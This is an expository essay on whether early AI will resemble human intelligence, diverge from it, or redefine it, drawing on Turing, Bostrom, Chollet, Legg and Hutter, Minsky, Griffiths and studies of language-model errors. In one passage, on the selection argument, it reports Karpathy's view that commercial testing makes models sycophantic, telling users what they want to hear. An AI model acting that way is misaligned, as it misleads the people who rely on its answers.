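# Will AI share human types of intelligence at first, and could it later redefine intelligence?

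## The claim and the definitions of intelligence behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do things for which people need intelligence. Researchers have borrowed ideas from the brain, given machines tasks that people find hard, and measured progress by comparing machines' scores with people's. Much of the writing about AI's future assumes that AI will resemble people at first, stop resembling them as it overtakes them, and may eventually define intelligence for itself.

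That thought contains three claims, and the argument goes better if they have separate names:

1. The first capable AI systems have a human-like pattern of abilities and methods (the human-start claim).
2. Systems grow less like humans as they pass human performance (the divergence claim).
3. Systems beyond human level could change what counts as intelligence (the redefinition claim).

None of these claims entails another. A brain emulation, a computer model that copies one particular person's brain neuron by neuron, would start out about as human-like as a machine can be. If it were run a million times faster, it would beat people at almost anything that rewards speed, but it would still think as that person thinks. The human-start claim would then be true and the divergence claim false. A system that owes nothing to brains or human examples, and that becomes less human-like as it improves,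 would show divergence without a human start. The redefinition claim depends instead on who sets the standards. The fast emulation might persuade everyone to adopt a new test of intelligence, while the other system might always be judged by tests that people write.

A machine need not be human-like when it first matches human intelligence overall, as the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Even if all intelligence lay on one scale, a system could reach the human level overall by being superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with insights beyond any person's alongside errors that few people would make, and they doubt that the single scale exists.

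Each use of "human-like" also needs a qualifier. A machine may match people in its cognitive profile (its scores across separate abilities), errors, internal representations or methods, and a match in one respect doesn't guarantee a match in the others. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, matched the results of a great human player by searching through vast numbers of positions, which no human does.

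### Where the claim comes from

The idea that a machine might think differently from a person is as old as the field. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. He then raised what he called a very strong objection to his own proposal, that a machine might lose the game while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". His only answer was that the objection would not matter if a machine could play the game well. Success therefore counts in a machine's favour, but failure may mean only that the machine is unlike a person.

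Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This is a kind of redefinition, though by people rather than by AI, and it has not gone as smoothly as he expected. Erika Johnson, of the University of California San Diego, reports that in a Turing test in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that the result hardly made the news, for the reason given in its title.

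*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of Turing's, is a clear precursor of the divergence claim. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would be better at it than people are. It could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good's summary of the paper also contains a version of the human-start claim. He thought the first such machine would most likely incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry, and that man would probably build it "in his own image". Machines would design all the later ones, and Good declined to guess "what principles they will devise".

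Good's idea of an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to be a quantity that can grow rapidly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that nobody can plot intelligence against time without a single scale for it. Whether such a scale exists depends on the definition of intelligence, and Good's argument alone does not supply one.

The end point of this process is usually called superintelligence. *Superintelligence*, a short essay by Bostrom (2009), defines it as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every cognitive domain of any significance. His 2014 book of the same title has nearly the same definition, with "virtually all domains of interest" in place of "every". Bostrom believed in superintelligence without holding the human-start claim. In the essay he described a range of routes to AI, from "completely unnatural techniques" to brain emulation. He thought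 the routes that imitate biology were more certain to succeed eventually, but that an unnatural or hybrid route might succeed sooner. He was firmer in the book. In a passage that Milan reproduces in *General artificial intelligences will be aliens*, he wrote that most AIs would probably be "extremely alien", and that their strengths and weaknesses would differ greatly from those of people even in the early stages.

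Dolgikh (2024) makes a recent and explicit version of the divergence claim in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, arguing that we have no reason to expect AI to develop as people did just because people build it. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, an online summary of the argument, says that past a certain point "resemblance breaks down" and imitation is no longer useful as a measure. In outline, Dolgikh reasons that a generally intelligent system has to cope with situations that its designers did not foresee and that advance training cannot fully cover, so it must explore its surroundings and revise how it processes what it finds. It may then form its own goals and values, and no procedure can guarantee that these will stay close to human ones. Since machines adapt much faster than people, small initial differences will compound.

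The argument is weak where it moves from adapting to drifting apart. A system that explores the same world as people might also arrive at the same solutions, and the first two steps don't rule this out. The claim remains a conditional forecast because, even according to the summary, present models do not yet explore and rebuild themselves in the required way. Their learning happens once and then stops. Dolgikh reports that GPT failed a slightly scrambled puzzle about the relative sizes of three made-up things, but presents this as a quick trial without statistical weight.

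### Language models, their training and their tests

Most of today's evidence on the three claims comes from language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The calculation is done by a neural network, which puts the text through a series of steps using a very large collection of numbers that are adjusted during training.

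Pretraining is the first stage. The network receives a stretch of text, written mostly by people, and has to predict the word that comes next. The training procedure then changes the numbers slightly so that the word the writer really used becomes more probable. The quantities of text are far outside human experience. Dolgikh puts the training text of an early ChatGPT at something like 450 billion sentences. A person who read one sentence every second, without sleep, for a hundred years would get through about three billion. (Dolgikh's own figure for the human reader is ten times higher, which looks like a slip in the arithmetic.)

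Current language models learn from results after pretraining. The developer gives the model problems whose outcomes a program can check, such as writing a proof, writing software that must pass certain tests, or winning a game. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Pretraining rewards a system for closely predicting what people wrote, while learning from results rewards a method that works equally whether it is familiar or one that no person would have thought of. Pretraining therefore matters most to the human-start claim, and learning from results to the divergence claim.

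A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, on which anyone can score a system. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gives benchmarks much of the credit for progress in AI, because the test is the same for everyone and easy to repeat. He also writes that when engineers or a training procedure optimize for a single score, they will take any shortcut that raises it, at the expense of whatever the score doesn't measure.

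As of December 2026, the strongest language models work as agents that use a computer, run programs and check their own output over long stretches. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 no longer distinguish between the best models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in November that AI developer Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled since late 2025, mostly through using AI agents in research.

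### Four accounts of intelligence

How intelligent such systems are depends on how one defines intelligence, and experts have never agreed on a definition. Chollet recounts that when Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen prominent psychologists to define it in 1986, each gave a somewhat different answer. Four accounts of intelligence matter for the three claims.

The oldest is the psychometric account, which starts from test scores. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, trace it to Alfred Binet, who in 1905 gave children thirty short tasks (naming parts of the body, comparing weights, remembering digits) and judged each child against others of the same age. Charles Spearman then drew attention to a regularity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others too, even when the tests have little in common on the surface. He put this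 down to a general factor, *g*. In the simplest version of the idea, the score of person *i* on test *j*, measured from the average, is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the person's general ability, $\lambda_j$ is how much the test draws on it, and $e_{ij}$ is everything specific to that person on that test. Raymond Cattell later distinguished fluid intelligence, the capacity to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has accumulated. The dominant theory today, named after Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with the general factor usually at the top. Below it are broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, working memory, long-term retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed, and below these are many narrow ones.

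IQ and the general factor, *g*, are both based on differences between people. An IQ of 115 (on the usual American scale) is one standard deviation above the average of a human population, and *g* is a pattern in how members of that population vary. A single machine therefore has no *g* until somebody decides which population it belongs to. Chollet also doubts that *g* is general in any wide sense, and compares it to physical fitness. People's results in running, swimming and throwing correlate, which produces a "physical *g*", but that doesn't mean a fit person could cope on the surface of Venus. Human minds are specialised in the same way. People can quickly find a route close to the shortest through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules.

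Legg and Hutter wanted a definition with no human population in it. They collected definitions by psychologists and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This they turned into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. It may describe a program, an animal or a human pushing buttons. An environment, $\mu$, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ measures the agent's success in environment $\mu$ by its expected total reward. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program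 that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight, which halves with each additional bit. The sum, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weighting is strong. Suppose one agent gets the full reward in an environment with a 20-bit description and nothing elsewhere, while another gets a tenth of the reward in an environment with a 10-bit description and nothing elsewhere. The second agent scores about one ten-thousandth, roughly a hundred times the first agent's one millionth, because its environment is simpler.

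Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the definition "non-anthropocentric", and the formula makes no reference to humans. However, no program can compute $K$ exactly, so nobody can compute the score either, and the values also depend on the choice of a reference machine, the computer on which program length is measured. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a further objection to the weights, which rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter defend the razor with an example from intelligence tests. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. But this shows only that people who write intelligence tests reward the simple answer. The case for the formula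 therefore relies on human judgement, and the example does not show that simple environments deserve nearly all the weight in a measure meant for every possible mind.

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge (priors), how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the practice. A developer can give a program skill without intelligence by supplying enough data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations with a good action for each. With enough entries, it could master any video game, but it could not handle any situation it had not stored.

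Chollet gives the distance between practice and test an exact meaning, which he calls generalization difficulty. With $K$ for program length as before, it is

$$GD = \frac{K(\mathit{Sol} \mid \mathit{TrainSol})}{K(\mathit{Sol})}$$

*TrainSol* is the shortest program that handles the practice situations perfectly. *Sol* is the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces *Sol* when given *TrainSol*. The fraction is zero, meaning the task demands no adaptation, if the practice solution already handles the test, and it approaches one if the practice solution is no help. A system is more intelligent if it overcomes more of this difficulty with the same prior knowledge and practice.

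Chollet holds that intelligence can be assessed only over a chosen range of tasks, and that the tasks of human life are the only range anyone can now assess. He rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale for this reason. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of grid puzzles that presuppose only what infants seem to be born with, such as a notion of objects and of small numbers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of such definitions, identifies the reference group in his account as ordinary humans facing a new puzzle. It also raises the concern that a test built so tightly around one class of puzzle may measure a talent for that class.

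On the last account, which companies and newspapers mostly use, intelligence is performance across the tasks that people do. Marvin Minsky took this approach in 1968 when he defined AI as the science of getting machines to do what would require intelligence in a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a similar description from Google DeepMind, of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Bostrom's superintelligence also belongs here, with a higher threshold. Although this account is easy to apply to any one task, it is hard to apply to all of them together because somebody has to list and weight them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a model that does this and gives an intelligence of 3.56. Another equally plausible model would give a very different result.

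### A chess engine and a language model under the four accounts

A chess engine such as Deep Blue ranks low under all four accounts, for different reasons. It cannot take most of the tests in a psychometric battery. Skill at chess is a sign of other abilities in people, because a person learns the game with the same mind that learns everything else, but the engine's skill is not a sign of any other ability. Legg and Hutter conclude that its universal intelligence is very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight and the engine fails in nearly all the others. They rank it below a crude program that only records which actions have tended to bring a reward after each observation. On a list of human tasks, Deep Blue would get a superb mark for chess and zero for everything else.

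Under Chollet's definition, the engine scores zero because it acquires no skills, and he credits the intelligence to the engineers who produced it. If a program learns a game by practice, its learning process can have a score, though the score may still be poor. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

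Accounts of intelligence give different results for current language models. These models can take the verbal parts of an IQ test and many of the visual ones, and by 2024 language models had scored above the human average on such tests. It is less clear what the scores mean. Among people, a good score goes together with a wider set of capacities, which is why the test is worth giving, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume the same connection in a machine. The tests are also meant for people who have not practiced them, and a model may have read thousands of similar items. The safer psychometric procedure is to look at the whole profile of abilities, which is uneven in current systems.

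The universal intelligence of a language model is unknown and hard even to guess. Describing English, or a hospital, or the tax code takes a very long program, so the environments in which these models are most useful carry almost no weight in the sum. The score would depend mostly on how well the model picks up small, abstract regularities from rewards alone. The model would presumably score higher than Deep Blue, since it can at least attempt a game it has never seen. Nobody can say how it would compare with a person, and Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would do. They noted that much of the human brain serves the human senses and that some learning algorithms might score higher.

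Under the skill-acquisition account, how intelligent a model is depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system includes pretraining, its experience is enormous and its efficiency correspondingly low. If the system is only the finished model, its weights no longer change, but it can still adapt within a single conversation. Given three solved examples of a new puzzle, it may solve the fourth, which is the ability ARC tests. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) presents a related theory that defines efficiency as the useful structure a system gains divided by the work it dissipates in learning. A system that has stopped learning has a current efficiency of zero, but the structure it built earlier remains, and under this theory that is also a form of intelligence.

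Language models do best when intelligence is defined as performance across human tasks. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues concluded in a *Nature* commentary, excerpted by Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that by reasonable standards generally intelligent machines already exist. In its comparison, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats such a result as a possible sign that the definition is so loose that existing systems pass it trivially. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it is about which tasks to include and how well a system must perform them.

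Three of the four accounts therefore draw on humans. The psychometric account is based on a human population, human tests, and the human outcomes, such as success at school, used to validate those tests. The performance account uses human tasks and a human pass mark. Chollet's ratio would work for other ranges of tasks, but he deliberately uses human tasks and human priors.

This affects the divergence claim. People are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and unable to do it in four. Suppose a machine learned to do it well in seven. IQ tests and lists of human jobs don't include this ability, so on those two accounts the machine would be no more intelligent than before, and its profile would look no less human. Its universal intelligence would rise very slightly, because some computable environments reward that ability. On Chollet's account, the answer would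 depend on whether anyone had included fitting seven-dimensional shapes together among the tasks that matter.

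## Reasons for and against expecting a human-like start

There are four different reasons to expect AI to start out human-like. Language models learn from what people write (the inheritance argument). People choose the tasks that AI systems train on and reward the answers they like (the selection argument). Any mind that has to cope with the same world as humans, with scarce resources, will find similar solutions (the convergence argument). A machine copied from a human brain would start out as human as the brain's owner (the emulation argument). These arguments don't all support the same kind of human-likeness, since a good reason to expect human-like knowledge, for instance, may be a poor reason to expect human-like methods.

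### The inheritance argument

What people write depends on what they know, want and infer. A language model that becomes very good at predicting their writing through pretraining must therefore contain something that serves the same purpose as human knowledge and inference. If the easiest way to serve that purpose is the way people do it, the model will have human-like methods as well as human-like output.

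The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, accepts much of this. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, too soon to have learned how from scratch, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers needs a head start too. Developers aren't going to rerun evolution, so they train the network on documents from the internet instead. Karpathy calls this step, pretraining, "our crappy evolution", but he doesn't think it produces anything like an animal or a person. He calls the resulting systems ghosts, imperfect replicas distilled from humanity's documents. In an interview that Willison (2025) excerpts, he describes training by imitation as "starting off at a different point" in the space of intelligences.

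It is doubtful that a model trained on what people write will think the way they do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) propose in *Embers of Autoregression* that the way to understand any intelligent system is to look at the problem that shaped it. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which are related to them but depend much less on buried seeds. A language model is shaped by the problem of predicting internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected it to be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on mechanical tasks where probability should make no difference.

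"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, in which the models did better when the correct answer was a probable sequence of words. In one task, the model had to decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the message was probable and 13% of the time when it was improbable. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The rarity of the task also mattered. A shift of 13 places is over a hundred times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not having been planned from the beginning when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it turned the same sentence into a fluent remark about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

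People also tend to read what they expect to read, so some sensitivity to probability is human-like. But a person with a pencil and a copy of the alphabet would find shifting letters by 12 no harder than shifting them by 13. GPT-4's errors on this task were less like human errors because it had learned the statistics of human writing.

Learning from results weakens the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to work through problems in steps before answering. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Some rare tasks differed from common ones only in how much work they took. The model made acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or second letters of words,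 but it produced far more intermediate text when using the second letters. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, and later training may have reduced the effect further. They still show that a system trained on human text can have weaknesses that come from the learning task rather than from people.

Neuroscience gives another reason to doubt that AI will start out human-like. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues point out in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024) that the human brain handles language and thought separately. Brain scans show a network of areas that responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or think about what someone else believes. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. A system could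 therefore master language without acquiring the rest of human thought.

A model could also learn more than fluency from text, as Mahowald and colleagues concede, because people write down so much of their knowledge and reasoning. Models have since become so good at mathematics and programming that fluency alone is unlikely to explain their ability. They evidently have some method of solving problems, but it may not be a human one. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, a 2025 guide to using models in psychology, notes that a model reads so much more than any person that it can find statistical patterns that play no part in human thinking. The inheritance argument is therefore fairly strong for what a model knows and how it expresses itself, but much weaker for how it gets its answers.

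### The selection argument

Even a system that learned nothing from human text would have human developers, who decide which problems it practices on and which versions to keep. Their customers decide which products succeed. If people keep preferring systems that do human tasks in ways they find natural, the surviving systems should be human-like.

Karpathy notes that people are involved at every stage of building a language model. They write the pretraining text, select the examples for the next stage, and adjust the mix of problems on which the model learns from results. In *The space of minds*, an essay from November 2025, he calls the whole process "commercial evolution". Companies test different versions of a model on many users and keep those that bring people back. He thinks this makes models sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear.

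Sycophancy illustrates the problem with the argument. People approve of what pleases them, which need not resemble them. They often want something that differs from them, such as a calculator that is faster than a clerk and makes fewer mistakes. In a 2017 essay against the idea of superhuman AI, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that AI's chief asset is that it thinks differently from people. He compares it to artificial flight. Inventors studied flapping wings but eventually built a propeller on a fixed wing, which no animal uses to fly.

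People also don't select for every part of human intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that machines can more easily reach an adult's level at board games or intelligence tests than a one-year-old's level at seeing and moving about. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, so they now take us no conscious effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and we notice how hard it is. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky similarly argued that standing on two feet feels easy only because complex machinery in the brain handles it with little involvement from the parts we think with.

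People choosing tasks for a machine tend to pick the ones they find hard and forget the ones everybody can do. Similarly, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) observe in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that employers assess job applicants on what sets them apart, assuming they all share the same basic abilities to perceive, reason and communicate. This assumption is reasonable for adult humans but not for AI systems, which don't share our evolution, childhood or brain design. According to Prunty and colleagues, the ability to perceive and act reliably in cluttered, natural surroundings is still fragile in systems that otherwise seem highly capable.

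Natural selection has no such gap, or a much smaller one. Karpathy remarks that an animal may die if it fails at any of its many tasks, while a language model can stay in use even if it cannot count the letters in a word. Selection by people therefore gives a system a human-like set of tested skills and unpredictable weaknesses in whatever nobody thought to test. It can also make the system seem more human than it is. McCoy and colleagues warn that tests designed for people tend to reveal the properties that people and models share and miss those that only models have.

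### The convergence argument

Minsky argued in his essay that we could talk to intelligent aliens if they wanted to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. He called his arguments "very weak" but set them out at some length, and they apply to machines as well as to aliens.

His first reason was economic. Every mind must manage limited space, time and materials. Dividing the world into separate objects helps because the same mental machinery can then deal with many different things, and goals help by showing which uses of time are worthwhile. His second reason, which he called sparseness, was that anything resembling certain ideas is either identical to them or vastly more complicated. Minds that search through simple ideas first will therefore keep finding the same ones.

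Minsky based this on an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow, in which they set out to examine all possible computer programs in order of size. They wrote the programs as Turing machines, minimal computers defined by a short table of rules, and got through a few thousand. Most of the machines stopped, erased their input or looped. All the others that did anything interesting were in effect counting, because they repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky concluded that any growing mind would come across this kind of counting long before any alternative. He also invited readers to try to invent an arithmetic without the number 4. If 2 and 2 make 5, then 5, 7 and 9 have to be even, and one has only given the old numbers new names.

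This argument is good for arithmetic but less convincing for minds, because the machines in the experiment were about as small as a program can be, and a human mind is nowhere near the beginning of the list. Minsky accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. He still listed seven ingredients he expected intelligent aliens to share with us, including memories, planning, symbols for causes, and subgoals, which break a hard problem into easier ones. He also limited the argument to relatively early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival and controlling the physical world. If he was right, convergence would favour the human-start claim and leave room for the divergence claim.

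A more recent version, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, has the opposite implication for what comes later. Huh and colleagues proposed it, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews it. Under the hypothesis, networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks get larger and better, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. A network's internal representation of an item, such as a picture or a sentence, is the pattern of numbers that the item produces inside it. Two networks have similar representations if the items that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other.

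Huh and colleagues offer several mechanisms that could lead networks to similar representations. Each additional task rules out some representations that worked for the earlier ones, so a network trained on many tasks has fewer options left. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly. (This is close to Minsky's sparseness.) Brains represent the same world, so they might be approaching the same model, although the evidence from brain scans is mixed. If this is right, systems should develop more human-like representations as they improve, at least until they can do without the simplifications the human brain makes. Even with the same representations, they could still use different methods from ours.

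### Limits that machines do not share

Minsky correctly assumes in his economic argument that resources are scarce for every mind, but they are scarcer for some minds than for others. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) attributes much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to three limits on people's resources.

People have little time to learn. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not have survived, and even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience. People therefore need good inductive biases, meaning whatever influences a learner's conclusions besides the data. Machines can often use more data instead, as language models do in pretraining.

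People also have a fixed amount of computation, a single brain, which they have to spend carefully. Griffiths uses a formula from the theory of rational metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. A thinker with limited resources chooses the computation $c$ that maximizes

$$\max_a E_{p_c(x \mid a)}\big(u(x)\big) - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $x$ is an outcome, and $u(x)$ is how good the outcome is. $p_c(x \mid a)$ is the thinker's estimate, after doing the computation, of how likely the action is to lead to that outcome. The first term is the expected value of the action that looks best after thinking, and the second is a penalty for the computation used. Shortcuts are worth some loss of quality when this penalty is large, but there is much less reason to take them when it is almost zero.

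Griffiths counts subgoals among the shortcuts, which directly contradicts Minsky. With enough computation, a system could plan to the final goal without subgoals. His example is the Rubik's cube. Computer calculations have shown that any position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions fill a huge lookup table and have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using a method that fits in a booklet. They memorize dozens or hundreds of short sequences and aim for intermediate stages, such as a completed side.

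The last limit is on communication. People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they have language, teaching, writing and institutions that collect knowledge over generations. A machine can copy what it has learned directly to another machine. Griffiths therefore expected that machines without this limit might lack these parts of human intelligence.

That expectation has not held up very well for language models. They can be copied perfectly, yet they are better at language than at almost anything else, because they learned from the writing of people who needed it. Their use of subgoals may also come from learning from people. The model o1 broke problems into steps, as Minsky would have predicted, but it was also presumably trained on many step-by-step human solutions. A model trained on human text can pick up habits that come from human limits without having those limits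 itself. Griffiths explains why people have these traits and why a machine that developed independently might not, but he does not show that a machine that learns from people will lack them.

Machines still have some limits. No computer could hold a lookup table for most of the problems people care about, so subgoals or something like them may remain useful at any realistic scale. Griffiths himself describes a space probe that would face all three human limits because it has to act on its own with little power and a slow, narrow connection to Earth. He would expect it to have characteristics similar to those of people.

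### The space of possible minds

Some writers doubt a human-like start on more general grounds. Shanahan (2018) takes the title of *The Space of Possible Minds* from a phrase by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. The space includes every mind that has evolved on Earth, any that exist elsewhere, those that could have evolved but didn't, and every kind of AI we might build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has long argued that human minds occupy a tiny region of this space. Karpathy describes all animal intelligence as a single point in it, "or a little cloud". Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many.

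The large space of possible minds is a reason to doubt that a mind must be like ours, but its size alone is weak evidence about what the first capable AI systems will be like. Developers do not pick a program at random from the whole space. They start from particular places, such as a large collection of human text, and a search that starts next to a tiny region can be quite likely to reach it. Minsky argued that any search is likely to come across simple ideas first. The size of the space matters most for a system that has no human starting point and few of our constraints.

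Kelly objects to the idea of a single scale of intelligence. He thinks nobody can rank a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence, because intelligence consists of many kinds of cognition and each species has its own combination. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could. In his view, human intelligence is one specific combination in a corner of the space of possible combinations, and improving systems don't have to pass through it.

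If Kelly is right, a system doesn't reach the human level at a single moment, and calculators passed it at arithmetic long ago. The claim that AI will start out human-like then has to be about a system's cognitive profile during the period when it matches people at many things, and it can still be true in that form. Kelly also argues that no mind can be the best in every dimension, because engineering always involves trade-offs. This holds for minds with the same resources, but a machine with far more memory and computation than a brain could face trade-offs and still beat people at everything.

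### The emulation argument

If its premises are true, the emulation argument gives the strongest reason to expect human-like AI. The premises are that a person's thinking depends on how the parts of the brain are organized and interact, and that a computer can reproduce this organization in enough detail. The emulation would then have that person's memories, errors and methods, under any definition of intelligence.

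Kelly argues that a computer cannot do this in practice. In theory, any computer can carry out the computations of any other, given unlimited time and memory. Real machines have neither, so Kelly infers that very human-like thought requires very human-like tissue. He adds that the closer one gets to real brain tissue, the cheaper it is to make a human, which takes nine months. His inference goes too far. An emulation that took a week to think of a reply would be useless in conversation, but if it went through the same steps as the brain, its thinking would be no less human. Kelly's point is better as an argument about cost. He is also right that people think with their bodies, so an emulated brain might need a simulated body before it behaved normally.

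The claim that AI will start out human-like is about the first capable AI systems, and language models arrived before anyone had emulated a human brain. The brain-emulation argument still shows that an AI could start out human-like, but it no longer supports the prediction that AI will.

### Three imagined systems

The arguments lead to different conclusions for different machines, so it helps to apply them to three examples: an emulation of one person's brain, a model trained on text, and an agent that learned entirely by trial and error in a simulated world.

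On its first day, the emulation would be human in every respect except its circumstances. Its owners could teach it Chinese once and then make a thousand copies that already knew the language. According to Griffiths, much of human intelligence is a response to our inability to do this, but the emulation would still keep its human habits, at least for a while. McCoy and colleagues mention a physical equivalent, which is that people get backache from standing on two legs because our spines evolved in animals that walked on four.

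For a text-trained model, the arguments from inheritance and selection apply, the argument from convergence may apply, and the argument from emulation doesn't. Given these arguments and the replies to them, we would expect the model to know what people know, sound like them, and do well on the tasks they thought of testing, but we would be less confident that its methods are human-like. In rough agreement with this, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes current language and reasoning models as significantly different from brains in how they implement their abilities, and as fragile under small changes that would not bother a person.

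The simulated agent is the best test of convergence because it has no human examples to copy. Selection still has some effect, since people write the simulation and decide what earns a reward. Shanahan describes watching one such system, DeepMind's DQN, learn the video game Space Invaders. DQN moved its gunship aimlessly for hours but eventually became very good. Shanahan had the impression that it never understood the game as people do, in terms of objects, movements and rules about what follows what.

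If Shanahan is right, a system can perform a task very well without the concept of an object, which Minsky thought indispensable. But Shanahan was judging by how the system played and how slowly it learned, without examining its representations, and Space Invaders may be too simple to require the concept. Karpathy has a similar reservation about AlphaZero, which mastered Go without human games, because he considers Go a small, closed world, essentially a harder version of tic-tac-toe. An agent that had to survive in a rich simulated world, with few lives and little computing power, might well develop concepts of objects, causes and subgoals.

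### What each argument predicts

Testing any of this requires measuring human-likeness separately from ability. The *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes treating each mind as a point in a space, where distance from the origin represents overall competence and distance from the human point represents how alien the mind is. Two systems can then be equally competent but differ in how human-like they are. Suppose there are only two abilities, and people score 3 and 4. A machine that scores 4 and 3 and another that scores 5 and 0 are both as competent as people, at a distance of 5 from the origin, but their distances from the human point are about 1.4 and 4.5. These numbers depend on the choice of abilities and the units for each, so the method doesn't solve the problem of weighting.

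If the inheritance argument is right, a model's profile and errors will be most human-like after pretraining on human text, and less so when more of its training consists of learning from results. McCoy and colleagues' reply implies that when people and models decode the same ciphers, the models' accuracy should depend much more than people's on how common the cipher is in text. Researchers could run that comparison on each new generation of models.

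If selection makes systems human-like, they should be most human-like in the abilities that developers test and customers pay for, and much less so in things that any adult can do and nobody thinks to check. A profile that covers basic abilities as well as professional skills can show whether this is true. Prunty and colleagues' profiles have 18 dimensions, including memory, the control of attention, the understanding of objects and space, and social abilities.

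If minds converge without copying one another, agents trained separately in simulation, without human text or pictures, should develop representations that match one another's and, to some degree, ours. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that the match should improve as the agents become more capable. According to Minsky, it should be closest for simple ideas such as number, and might disappear in minds that have developed beyond the early stages. Researchers could use the same agents to test Griffiths's account by imposing the human limits one at a time. Limiting data should produce fast learning, limiting computation should produce subgoals, and preventing agents from copying their memories to each other should produce something like teaching or language.

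An emulation would have to pass the strictest test, which is to predict the original person's answers, including the mistakes, as well as that person's own answers from another day do. It would not have to match them exactly, because people do not give exactly the same answers when they take a test twice.

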